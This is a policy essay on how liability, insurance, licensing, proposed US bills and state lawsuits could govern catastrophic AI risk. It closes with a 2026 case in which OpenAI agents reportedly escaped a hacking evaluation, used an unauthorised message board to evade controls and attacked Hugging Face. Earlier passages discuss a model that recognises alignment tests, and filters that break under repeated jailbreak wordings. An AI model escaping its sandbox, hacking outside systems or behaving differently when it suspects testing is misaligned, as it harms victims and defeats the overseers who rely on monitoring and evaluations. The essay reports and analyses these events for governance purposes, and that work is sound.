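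With the drug trial's numbers, the developer would pay $2 billion at the start, whether or not an accident happened. The fee therefore solves the problem of missing warnings and removes the incentive to suppress them. However, it taxes risk, so it is no longer harm-based enforcement. It also depends on expert estimates as much as Weil's proposal does, and the survey method can't correct a mistake that most experts share.

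### The nuclear model

In the 1950s, American electricity companies were unwilling to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, which insurers would not offer. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited the companies' liability, required them to buy insurance, and promised government money for larger losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes three layers of protection: about $500 million from insurers, then about $13 billion provided jointly by the nuclear industry, and then government money.

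Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a similar system for AI events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have done. Liability would be:

- strict, because the developer is usually in the best position to reduce the danger;
- exclusive, so that victims could sue only the developer, which would reduce litigation and let insurers concentrate their money on one company;
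- capped, because unlimited liability would make premiums unaffordable, but with a cap well above what the developer could pay by itself;
- insured, so that even an overconfident developer would face a regular bill for the risk.

A cap can strengthen or weaken the incentive to take care, depending on the size of the company. In the earlier example of a 0.1 percent risk of a $10 trillion disaster, a start-up with $2 billion in assets has an expected liability of $2 million. If it has to buy $20 billion of insurance at a fair price, it pays $20 million, ten times as much. The company with $200 billion in assets has an expected liability of $200 million, which a $20 billion cap would reduce to $20 million. Trout estimates that $20 billion is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Private insurance can therefore correct the incentives of small developers much better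 than those of the largest ones. Even $200 million is only 2 percent of the expected harm of $10 billion.

Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI. Engineers know how to run a reactor safely, so regulators can control the danger and the liability cap mainly affects who pays the victims. No regulator could write rules to make every future AI model safe, so Weil wants developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes themselves. This is a strong objection to any cap below the developer's assets, but a weaker one to Trout's proposal, which would set the cap above them.

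### When do insurers actually reduce risk?

Insurance can make accidents more likely, because a company that doesn't have to pay for its mistakes has less reason to avoid them. Insurers can counteract this problem, which economists call moral hazard, by charging careless customers more, inspecting them or refusing to cover them. American Nuclear Insurers, the private insurer of nuclear plants, employs engineers to inspect the plants and charges more if they find problems. The government, by contrast, used to charge each plant a fee based only on its maximum power output, which gave the operator no reason to run it more safely.

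Trout's 2025 article reviews evidence from many industries to find out when insurers do more good than harm. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has an interest in the answer, but the article covers failures as well as successes. Some studies of frequent, minor pollution found that insurance made it worse, but insurance appears to have reduced the harm from rare and serious pollution, such as leaks from underground storage tanks.

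Insurers make the most effort when they could lose a great deal on one customer, and they give much more attention to policies above roughly $100 million. Specialist insurers and mutuals, which their customers own, tend to do better than general insurers. An insurer with no competitors has more reason to pay for safety research, because no rival can profit from the results.

Clear and strict liability also matters because an insurer can save money either by reducing harm or by helping its customer avoid blame. Some cyber insurers, for example, have hired lawyers who hid damaging information about security breaches. Adding an insurer can therefore make the problem of suppressed warnings worse.

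Trout uses these findings to compare two ways of making AI insurance compulsory:

| | Weaker design | Stronger design |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy it | Many developers and the businesses that use their models | The few developers of the most advanced models |
| What it covers | Mostly small, frequent harms | Specific catastrophic risks |
| Amount of cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
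| Can insurers exclude catastrophes? | Yes | No |
| Can a developer use an insurer it owns? | Yes | No |
| Expected effect on safety | Little | A specialist insurer with good reason to study and reduce the danger |

The prediction for AI rests on theory and on experience in other industries, since nobody has tried the stronger design. AI could produce both dangers that insurers know about and dangers they haven't considered. Insurers have priced some rare dangers of the first kind well, including nuclear accidents, but they failed badly with the second kind, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long business closures during the COVID-19 pandemic.

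Insurers are also unlikely to sell the insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* finds that most AI risk now falls under policies that neither mention it nor charge for it, and that insurers are starting to exclude it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists a limit on the maximum loss as one condition for insuring a risk, which the risk of extinction can't meet. Even for smaller catastrophes, Trout expects the market to fail if the law requires much more than $500 million of cover. The requirement would then stop the development of advanced models even if nobody had judged them unsafe.

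Trout proposes that the government should encourage the leading developers to form a mutual insurer, and should threaten to make insurers provide the cover jointly if the developers don't. A mutual could borrow engineers from the developers, who know the technology best. However, its owners would also pay its premiums, so regulators would have to make sure it didn't charge too little for the risk.

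## What does licensing do instead, and what evidence does it need?

Compulsory insurance would make a developer satisfy an insurer before releasing a model. Under licensing, a public authority decides instead, and the developer has to wait until its evidence satisfies that authority, even if nobody has been hurt.

### How the United States came to license drugs

In 1937 the drug company S.E. Massengill began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine for strep throat. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI models, recounts that the company had checked the product's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not whether it was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, an antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. Federal law banned false labels but didn't require safety tests. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the remaining stock only because the word "elixir"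 falsely implied that the product contained alcohol.

In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but a company could go ahead if the FDA didn't object within 60 days. That default nearly let thalidomide onto the market. In September 1960 a company applied to sell the sedative, which was already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety data were poor, and she had to keep rejecting the application as incomplete to stop it from taking effect automatically. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. *Certified Safe* counts 17 cases in the United States, where the company had given samples to doctors.

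Kelsey didn't know about the birth defects when she first refused to approve thalidomide. She objected to weak data and, a little later, to reports of nerve damage. Licensing can therefore give some protection against dangers nobody has thought of, because a company that can't answer the obvious questions has to wait, and people may discover other problems in the meantime. It gives much less protection if the product passes all the obvious tests.

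In 1962 Congress abolished automatic approval and required companies to prove that new drugs work as well as that they are safe. The process now goes roughly as follows:

1. The company tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals to look for toxic effects.
2. It sends the FDA the results and a plan for human trials. Silence still means yes at this stage, because the trials can start after 30 days unless the FDA objects.
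3. Phase 1 trials give the drug to between 20 and 100 people to find a safe dose. Phase 2 trials involve up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 trials usually involve 300 to 3,000.
4. The company applies for approval and hands over all its results, including the bad ones. A team of FDA experts has 6 to 10 months to review them and can investigate anything the company has reported.
5. The FDA approves the drug for particular uses or tells the company what is missing. Without approval, the company may not sell it.
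6. After approval, the company must keep reporting side effects, and the FDA can require new warnings or withdraw its approval.

Monitoring after approval is necessary because trials are too small to reveal rare harms. Suppose a drug kills one patient in 10,000. If 3,000 people take it in a trial, there is about a 74 percent chance that it kills none of them. If ten million people later take it, it will kill about 1,000 of them.

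### Calculating the risk of an accident that has never happened

Drug trials are acceptable because a few volunteers bear a risk that would otherwise fall on many patients. Nobody can run a trial of reactor meltdowns, so nuclear engineers estimate the risk with an event tree, a diagram that starts with a fault and branches at each safety system according to whether it works or fails.

Suppose a coolant pipe breaks in a particular reactor once in 100 years on average. The emergency cooling system fails once in every 1,000 times it has to start, and a backup fails once in every 10. The tree has three possible endings:

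- The emergency system works: 0.01 × 0.999 = 0.00999 a year.
- The emergency system fails but the backup works: 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.000009 a year.
- Both fail and the reactor core overheats: 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.000001 a year, or one in a million.

Engineers can estimate all three inputs from records of pipes, pumps and valves, even if no reactor of this type has had a serious accident. They then repeat the calculation for other faults and add up the results. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission compares the total with a benchmark of one case of serious core damage per reactor in 10,000 years.

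The tree also shows that making the backup fail half as often would halve the risk of this accident, whereas adding a fourth layer of protection that rarely worked would hardly reduce it.

The multiplication is correct only if the backup still fails just one time in ten when the emergency system has already failed. This is often untrue, because one event can disable both. Suppose a flood severe enough to break the pipe and disable both cooling systems occurs once in 10,000 years. The risk of an overheated core then rises from one in a million a year to about 101 in a million, almost all of it from the flood. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the outside power supply, the tsunami that followed flooded most of the emergency generators, and three reactors melted down.

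The inputs can also be wrong. To be 95 percent confident that a cooling system fails less than once in 1,000 starts, engineers need about 3,000 successful starts in a row. A plant that tests its system monthly would need 250 years. Engineers therefore combine records from many plants, which helps only if the plants are similar.

Finally, an event tree leaves out any fault that nobody thought to include. The first large study of this kind, published in 1975, produced the government-commissioned estimate of reactor accidents that proved less accurate than the insurers' figure. Outside reviewers concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island happened two months later. But the reviewers also thought the method was valuable, and companies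 seeking approval for a new reactor design now have to submit such an analysis.

### What could an AI developer show?

AI developers already run capability tests, which check whether a model can do something dangerous, such as explain how to make a pathogen or break into a computer network. The results can form part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

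The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it can't cause a catastrophe. If experts try hard to get dangerous help from a model and fail, a regulator has a good reason to approve it. This argument stops working as models improve. The developer must then argue either that its safeguards would stop people from misusing the model or that the model wouldn't try to do harm.

An event tree can represent the safeguards, but the numbers are less reliable than for a reactor because attackers deliberately look for cases in which the safeguards fail. Suppose a filter blocks 999 of every 1,000 dangerous requests and a second check catches nine in ten of the rest, so that only one in 10,000 gets through. Someone who tries 10,000 different wordings has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one answer, even if each attempt is independent. In practice, attackers learn from their failures and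 share wordings that work. Developers can reduce the danger by banning suspicious users, but a regulator would need evidence about determined attackers and not just the average request.

It is even harder to show that a model wouldn't try to do harm, because the model may recognise the test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, studied a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. It reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96 percent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The finding doesn't mean that the model behaved better as a result. But a model with harmful aims would have a reason to behave well when it suspected a test, so good behaviour in these tests is weak evidence of how a model would behave elsewhere.

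Regulators have previously approved products that could detect when they were being tested. In 2015 American authorities revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered the problem by measuring emissions on ordinary roads, which is another reason for a licensing authority to keep collecting evidence after approval. Volkswagen's engineers had written the deception into the software, where investigators could find it, but if an AI model learned to behave differently during tests, its developer might not know.

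At present, an authority can make a fairly well-supported decision about a model that lacks dangerous abilities. If a model has them, no developer can supply safety evidence as good as a reactor designer's. Harm-based enforcement would let the company release such a model and a strict licensing system would not, so the choice between them depends mainly on whether it would be worse to release a model that causes serious harm or to block one that wouldn't have.

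### A worked-out proposal

*Certified Safe* sets out in detail how licensing could work for AI. It borrows mainly from the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new types of aircraft, and it imagines a new agency in the Department of Energy, the Federal AI Administration. Any model that needs more than a certain amount of computation to train would go through these steps:

1. Before training, the developer describes the model, the timetable, the abilities it expects, and its security measures. It can't start without the agency's permission.
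2. During training, the agency monitors progress. It writes a list of requirements for release, called the certification basis, and the developer plans an experiment to test each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the agency checks the results.
4. If the model meets every requirement, the agency issues a document that states how the developer may release it and what safety measures must continue.
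5. After release, the agency keeps monitoring and can order the developer to withdraw the model.

One reason to require permission before training is that someone could steal the model as soon as training finishes. A model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are effectively one computer file, and a thief who copies it gets the model without paying to train it. The developer could also use the model secretly inside the company. *Certified Safe* lists this secret use first among the difficulties of making a licensing system work.

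The proposal's other main difficulties are writing a complete list of requirements, designing reliable experiments to test them, choosing which models need approval, and keeping costs down. Two of its three urgent recommendations are to improve tests and to work out what a safe model would have to demonstrate. The proposal therefore has a detailed procedure for examining evidence that mostly doesn't exist yet. Setting up the procedure early could still be useful, because it would give companies a commercial reason to produce the evidence.

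The FAA's process may also be a weaker model than the proposal suggests. The proposal calls it "remarkably successful" and notes that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. That count excludes the 346 people killed when two FAA-approved Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the approval work, and the software that forced the planes' noses down relied on a single sensor.

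### Preventive regulators need evidence too

Licensing moves the burden of proof for each product, but somebody first has to decide which products need a licence and how safe they must be. An agency that makes those decisions may have to prove that there is a danger worth regulating.

The leading case concerns benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had good evidence of leukaemia at much higher concentrations but little evidence of it at 10. OSHA reasoned that nobody had identified a safe level for any substance that causes cancer, so it should set the limit at the lowest level industry could achieve.

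In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court rejected OSHA's new limit. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four justices, concluded that OSHA first had to find that the existing level posed a significant risk and that a stricter limit would reduce it. A fifth justice agreed with the result because he thought Congress had given OSHA too much power. Stevens wrote that the risk clearly wouldn't be significant if a glass of chlorinated water had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a fatal cancer. But he thought a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant if regularly breathing petrol vapour that contained benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal.

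The decision let OSHA act before deaths occurred and without calculating the risk exactly. Stevens allowed it to make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. This test is easier to meet than the one the Eleventh Circuit seemed to favour in LabMD, where "likely" excluded anything with a low probability. A one-in-a-thousand danger could justify an OSHA rule but probably not an FTC unfairness case.

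OSHA then did the calculation, estimating that exposure to benzene at 10 parts per million over an entire career would cause 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers. It reissued the same limit in 1987. The demand for evidence led to a much stronger justification for the rule, but workers went without its protection for nine years.

An AI agency would find that calculation much harder, because OSHA could study workers who had already developed leukaemia. Congress could avoid the problem by specifying in the statute which models need a licence, since the Benzene decision interpreted OSHA's statute and did not limit what Congress may require. If Congress instead told an agency to define and regulate "unsafe" AI, developers would have a strong precedent for demanding proof of a significant risk.

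### Are the risk estimates good enough?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can supply that proof for human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to estimate a probability. Forecasters can count similar past events, but there are none for extinction caused by AI. They can calculate from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but no comparable theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as too unreliable to justify burdensome restrictions.

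In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the typical AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3 percent. The typical "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on other questions, put it at 0.38 percent. The two groups argued for months, but their estimates didn't move much closer together. A good record on elections and wars may also be a poor guide to accuracy on this question, because forecasters can't learn from past extinctions.

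Licensing doesn't have to depend on a single estimate of extinction risk. An authority can ask whether a model helps untrained people make a pathogen, or whether a thief could copy its weights, and experiments can at least partly answer those questions. This is a better reply to Narayanan and Kapoor than multiplying the lower estimate, 0.38 percent, by eight billion people to get about 30 million expected deaths. That many expected deaths would justify a great deal of precaution, but Narayanan and Kapoor deny that the estimate is reliable.

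Someone still has to decide how strict the authority should be, and that decision depends on an estimate of the overall danger. Weil hopes liability can avoid much of the disagreement about that danger, though Weil's punitive damages require a similar estimate. Opponents of licensing also rely on an estimate, since releasing a model without approval is sensible only if the danger is small enough. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that are worthwhile across a wide range of estimates. Their argument is therefore strong against a long, expensive ban based on someone's estimate that the risk is 3 percent, but much weaker against requiring a company to test a model and secure its weights.

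### Delay, capture and definitions that age

Licensing can also keep useful products from people who need them. The economist Sam Peltzman found in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year fell by more than half after the 1962 law. Some of the missing drugs wouldn't have worked, but Peltzman concluded that patients lost more than they gained. Officials have a reason to be too cautious, because the public blames them for approving a drug that kills people but rarely notices a good drug that arrives late.

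Speed matters even more in AI, since the leading developers release new models every few months and a model could be surpassed before a ten-month review ended. An authority could reduce the delay by reviewing models during training, as *Certified Safe* proposes, and by hiring enough staff. Since 1992, the FDA has charged companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and its decisions have become considerably faster.

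A licence can also protect established companies from competition. If an application cost $20 million, it would take 2 percent of a $1 billion model budget but 40 percent of a start-up's $50 million budget. Suspicion is reasonable when a market leader asks for licensing, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did before the Senate in 2023. But a high threshold would spare start-ups from applying, and any company that trains a model above it already has a lot of money. A threshold can't prevent the kind of capture illustrated by the 737 MAX, in which the regulator has too few engineers of its own and depends on the company's. This is a serious risk in AI because a few companies employ many of the experts.

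A threshold also goes out of date. *Certified Safe* notes that the best language model of 2021 had 280 billion parameters, a rough measure of size, and that by the end of 2023 a model with 7 billion outperformed it on a standard test. A fixed limit on computation would eventually miss dangerous models that take less computation to train. Letting officials change the limit could keep it current, but it would also create more uncertainty for companies and give officials more power.

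### The bills before Congress

Americans began to debate AI licensing much more seriously in 2026. The lawyer Charlie Bullock attributes this largely to Anthropic's Mythos model, whose hacking abilities alarmed officials in April. He notes that senior members of the Trump administration spoke of considering a mandatory scheme like the FDA's. President Trump's order in June created a voluntary scheme and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, objected the same day that a voluntary scheme "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026).

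Three of the main bills differ in how close they come to a licence:

| Bill | What it covers | What evidence it requires | What can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for larger developers | A published plan for managing risks, yearly audits, and outside assessment of the largest developers | An order from the Secretary of Commerce, who must justify it |
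| American AI Security Act | The most powerful models | Tests by the National Security Agency (NSA) before release | Failure to give the NSA access |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | "Advanced" AI and superintelligence | For advanced AI, whatever a new department decides; for superintelligence, no evidence is enough | The lack of a permit, or the ban itself |

The FRONTIER Act would license inspectors instead of AI models. Its sponsors include Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) dates it to 23 July. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess whether they control catastrophic risk well enough. The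 bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, serious crimes by a largely unsupervised model, or a model that evades human control.

The inspectors would apply a lenient standard. Under the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The model in the earlier example of option value has a 1 percent chance of a permanent $1 trillion loss. Its expected benefit of $19.8 billion exceeds its expected loss of $10 billion, so it would pass, even though testing it first would be better for society.

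The bill's emergency powers are stronger. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use because of an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as one that is "present or impending". The Secretary could therefore argue that the risk exists today even if the disaster is unlikely or years away, which the FTC can't easily do under its unfairness test. But the government would still bear the burden of proof. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds, and states could not impose their own new duties on transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk.

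The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the bill's four kinds of reportable "critical safety incident" don't require any harm. The bill also lets officials raise its computation threshold but not lower it. That could free developers from unnecessary rules as computing gets cheaper, but it wouldn't help if smaller models became dangerous.

Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, introduced the American AI Security Act on 18 September. Mills (2026) reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that developers would have to give the NSA full access to their models before release. The agency would test whether the models could assist in cyberattacks or in developing chemical, biological or radiological weapons. These tests would give the government evidence that no victim could provide, but Mills does not describe any power for the government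 to refuse approval.

Mandatory tests can achieve little without the power to block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises another proposal, under which the Commerce Department's AI testing centre would have to evaluate models before release but couldn't block them. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The 1938 drug law had the same weakness, but it at least let the FDA stop a drug by objecting in time.

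The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, comes closest to licensing. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules and set up a model review process. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the result as a permit system in which the department could inspect a developer's data centres and adjust the definition of "advanced" as technology improves. Penalties would include up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*).

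For superintelligence, the bill goes beyond licensing because no developer could ever qualify for permission. It defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Some models already on sale arguably meet that description, so nobody would know what was illegal until courts decided how broad the range must be.

None of the three bills had become law by early December 2026. In August, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and add rules on keeping models contained. By 17 September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress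 ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a Congress with a Democratic majority. Wilkins reports growing support among Democrats for the Sanders and Casar bill, but it is unclear whether the party's moderates will vote for it.

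## What could enforcers do after AI agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026?

None of those bills was law in July 2026, when AI agents broke into an outside company during a test. American enforcers had one new state statute on advanced AI and many older laws on deception, hacking and public hazards.

OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking so that it could measure how well they hack. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, for about two and a half days. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own. OpenAI says it didn't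 know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it days later.

Hugging Face was the direct victim, and the agents allegedly obtained confidential information from its servers. In July it was unclear whether they had also taken customers' data. The attack caused no known deaths or physical injuries.

The attack on Hugging Face is the best available test of whether harm-based regulators can deal with catastrophic risk, and a fairly easy one. It was a precursor incident with an identifiable victim and a developer that could afford to pay. The courts were working, and there was time to learn from the attack before the next incident.

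### Why California's AI law did not clearly require a report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it.

That term depends partly on the statute's definition of catastrophic risk, which is nearly the same as the FRONTIER Act's. Both set the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or another serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

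The Hugging Face attack was a cyberattack by agents that had evaded their developer's control, so the conduct fits the definition well. The damage was far too small. SB 53 then lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Kind of incident | Did the attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
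| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No, because the harm was below the thresholds |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguably |

The last category requires no injury, but it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED concludes that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That reading is probably too generous to OpenAI, because this test was designed to measure hacking, not to elicit deception. California alleges that about 1,200 agents had used a message board OpenAI had not authorised, which looks like an attempt to get around controls. OpenAI could still reply that the agents were not deceiving it, or that the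 attack did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

A company initially makes that judgment itself, much as employers in New York City decide whether their hiring tools need an audit. SB 53 also exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so outsiders can't easily check what a company has reported.

### The bill California didn't pass

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security.

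SB 1047 would have required developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it. A model acting autonomously, without a user's request, would have counted as an incident if the behaviour demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The bill would therefore almost certainly have covered the Hugging Face attack, and possibly the agents' earlier escapes from the test environment.

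Legislators weakened SB 1047's enforcement in August 2024, before the veto. Under earlier versions, the attorney general could seek penalties for unsafe practices before they had harmed anyone. Anthropic, among others, had asked legislators to narrow that power. The amended bill allowed a penalty for breaking its safety rules only if the violation had caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could still ask a court for an injunction.

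That amendment might not have mattered once the agents had broken into Hugging Face, because by then there was a victim, but it would have mattered more in the weeks before. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises a lawsuit alleging that agents had found a way onto the internet by 26 May, about six weeks before the attack. To penalise OpenAI at that stage, the attorney general would have had to prove an imminent threat.

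### Florida's request for a halt

Because SB 53 gave enforcers so little to work with, they turned to general law. The first responses included a letter from 15 state attorneys general and a subpoena from Alabama. A letter can't compel a company to do anything, but it can make it harder for the company to deny later that it knew of a danger. A subpoena is more useful at this stage because it can compel a company to hand over documents.

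Florida had gone further by suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, before the attack. The complaint accuses them of advertising ChatGPT as safe and reliable while the chatbot encouraged suicides and helped mass shooters. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten claims, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

On 28 September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, used the same case to seek a temporary injunction. He asked the court to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). He cited incidents in which OpenAI's systems had hacked other companies' servers and entered government websites, sometimes without OpenAI's knowledge (Sutton, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, 2026).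 It is unclear how the court responded.

A temporary injunction is the fastest way to restrain a company through the courts. Florida judges normally require a substantial likelihood that the applicant will win the case, irreparable harm without the order, no adequate alternative remedy, and a benefit to the public. The attack makes irreparable harm easier to argue. It helps less in showing that Florida is likely to win, because the June complaint is about what ChatGPT told its users, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a research environment. A judge might well ask why misleading advertisements for a chatbot justify stopping the company from training a different model.

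### A lawsuit without the victim

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. Hugging Face had not sued. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, attributed this to "structural reasons", according to Bot Mutiny. A company that hosts other developers' models might not want to fight one of the largest of them. Shavell considers whether victims can trace an injury and whether they find a lawsuit worthwhile. Hugging Face did not sue even though it knew that it had been attacked and by whom.

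LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs sue only if they have lost money or property. To meet that requirement, LASST says its staff diverted "dozens of hours" to brief regulators, other groups and the public about the attack. A 2023 California Supreme Court decision supports this argument. The court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna on similar grounds, after the association's staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to one of Aetna's policies. LASST will have to show that its briefings served an existing mission and weren't preparation for the lawsuit.

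It must also address what OpenAI knew. California's computer-crime statute punishes people who access a system "knowingly" and without permission. Since January 2026, another state law has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. That removes one defense but doesn't establish that OpenAI knew. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST alleges actual knowledge or "willful blindness" by OpenAI's employees or officers.

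LASST's most damaging allegation on this point is that OpenAI took a compromised part of the test environment offline on 5 July and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The agents attacked Hugging Face within days. If OpenAI's staff understood that agents had been escaping, resuming looks close to wilful blindness. If they misunderstood the problem, it looks more like carelessness, which would fit the "unfair" part of LASST's case better than the hacking statute.

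LASST is seeking an order, not damages. The order would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents, and from using unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public. The ban on unauthorised access is clear, but it largely repeats existing law. It would make the consequences of another attack more serious for OpenAI without requiring it to take any particular precaution against one.

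### The FTC's demands

By 30 September the FTC had confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers, though it is unclear when the inquiry began. Axios reported that on 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas.

In an unfairness case over the attack on Hugging Face, the FTC could rely on a break-in that has already happened, whereas in LabMD it relied on a prediction. It would still have to show substantial injury to consumers. That may be harder because Hugging Face is a business, although the FTC protected small businesses in the Cox case. A deception case might be easier, since the agency could compare what a company told its customers about monitoring with what its records show.

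### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November. He relies on two general laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. The allegations are unproven.

The Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful", "unfair" and "fraudulent" business practices. Unlike LASST, the attorney general doesn't have to show lost money or property. A court can also issue an injunction against anyone who "proposes to engage" in such a practice.

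Bonta's deception claim is similar to an ordinary advertising case. OpenAI allegedly assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) also reports an allegation that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, the company's published policy on severe risks. A court can check a promise of continuous monitoring much more easily than a claim that a chatbot is "safe". If the records show that nobody was monitoring the agents, California won't need to prove how likely a catastrophe is.

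SB 53 could have helped enforcers even though it didn't clearly require an incident report. It forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires the largest developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. The complaint's title page doesn't cite SB 53, but California could cite a breach of it as an "unlawful" practice.

#### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of a considerable number of people. A traditional example is a factory that pollutes a town's air. The main remedy is abatement, which means removing the hazard, and a court can make the defendant pay for it.

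Abatement matters for catastrophic risk because it aims to prevent future harm. In 2014 a California judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund to remove lead paint from homes. Local governments did not have to wait for each child in those homes to be poisoned. But the case had started in 2000, an appeals court later narrowed the order, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

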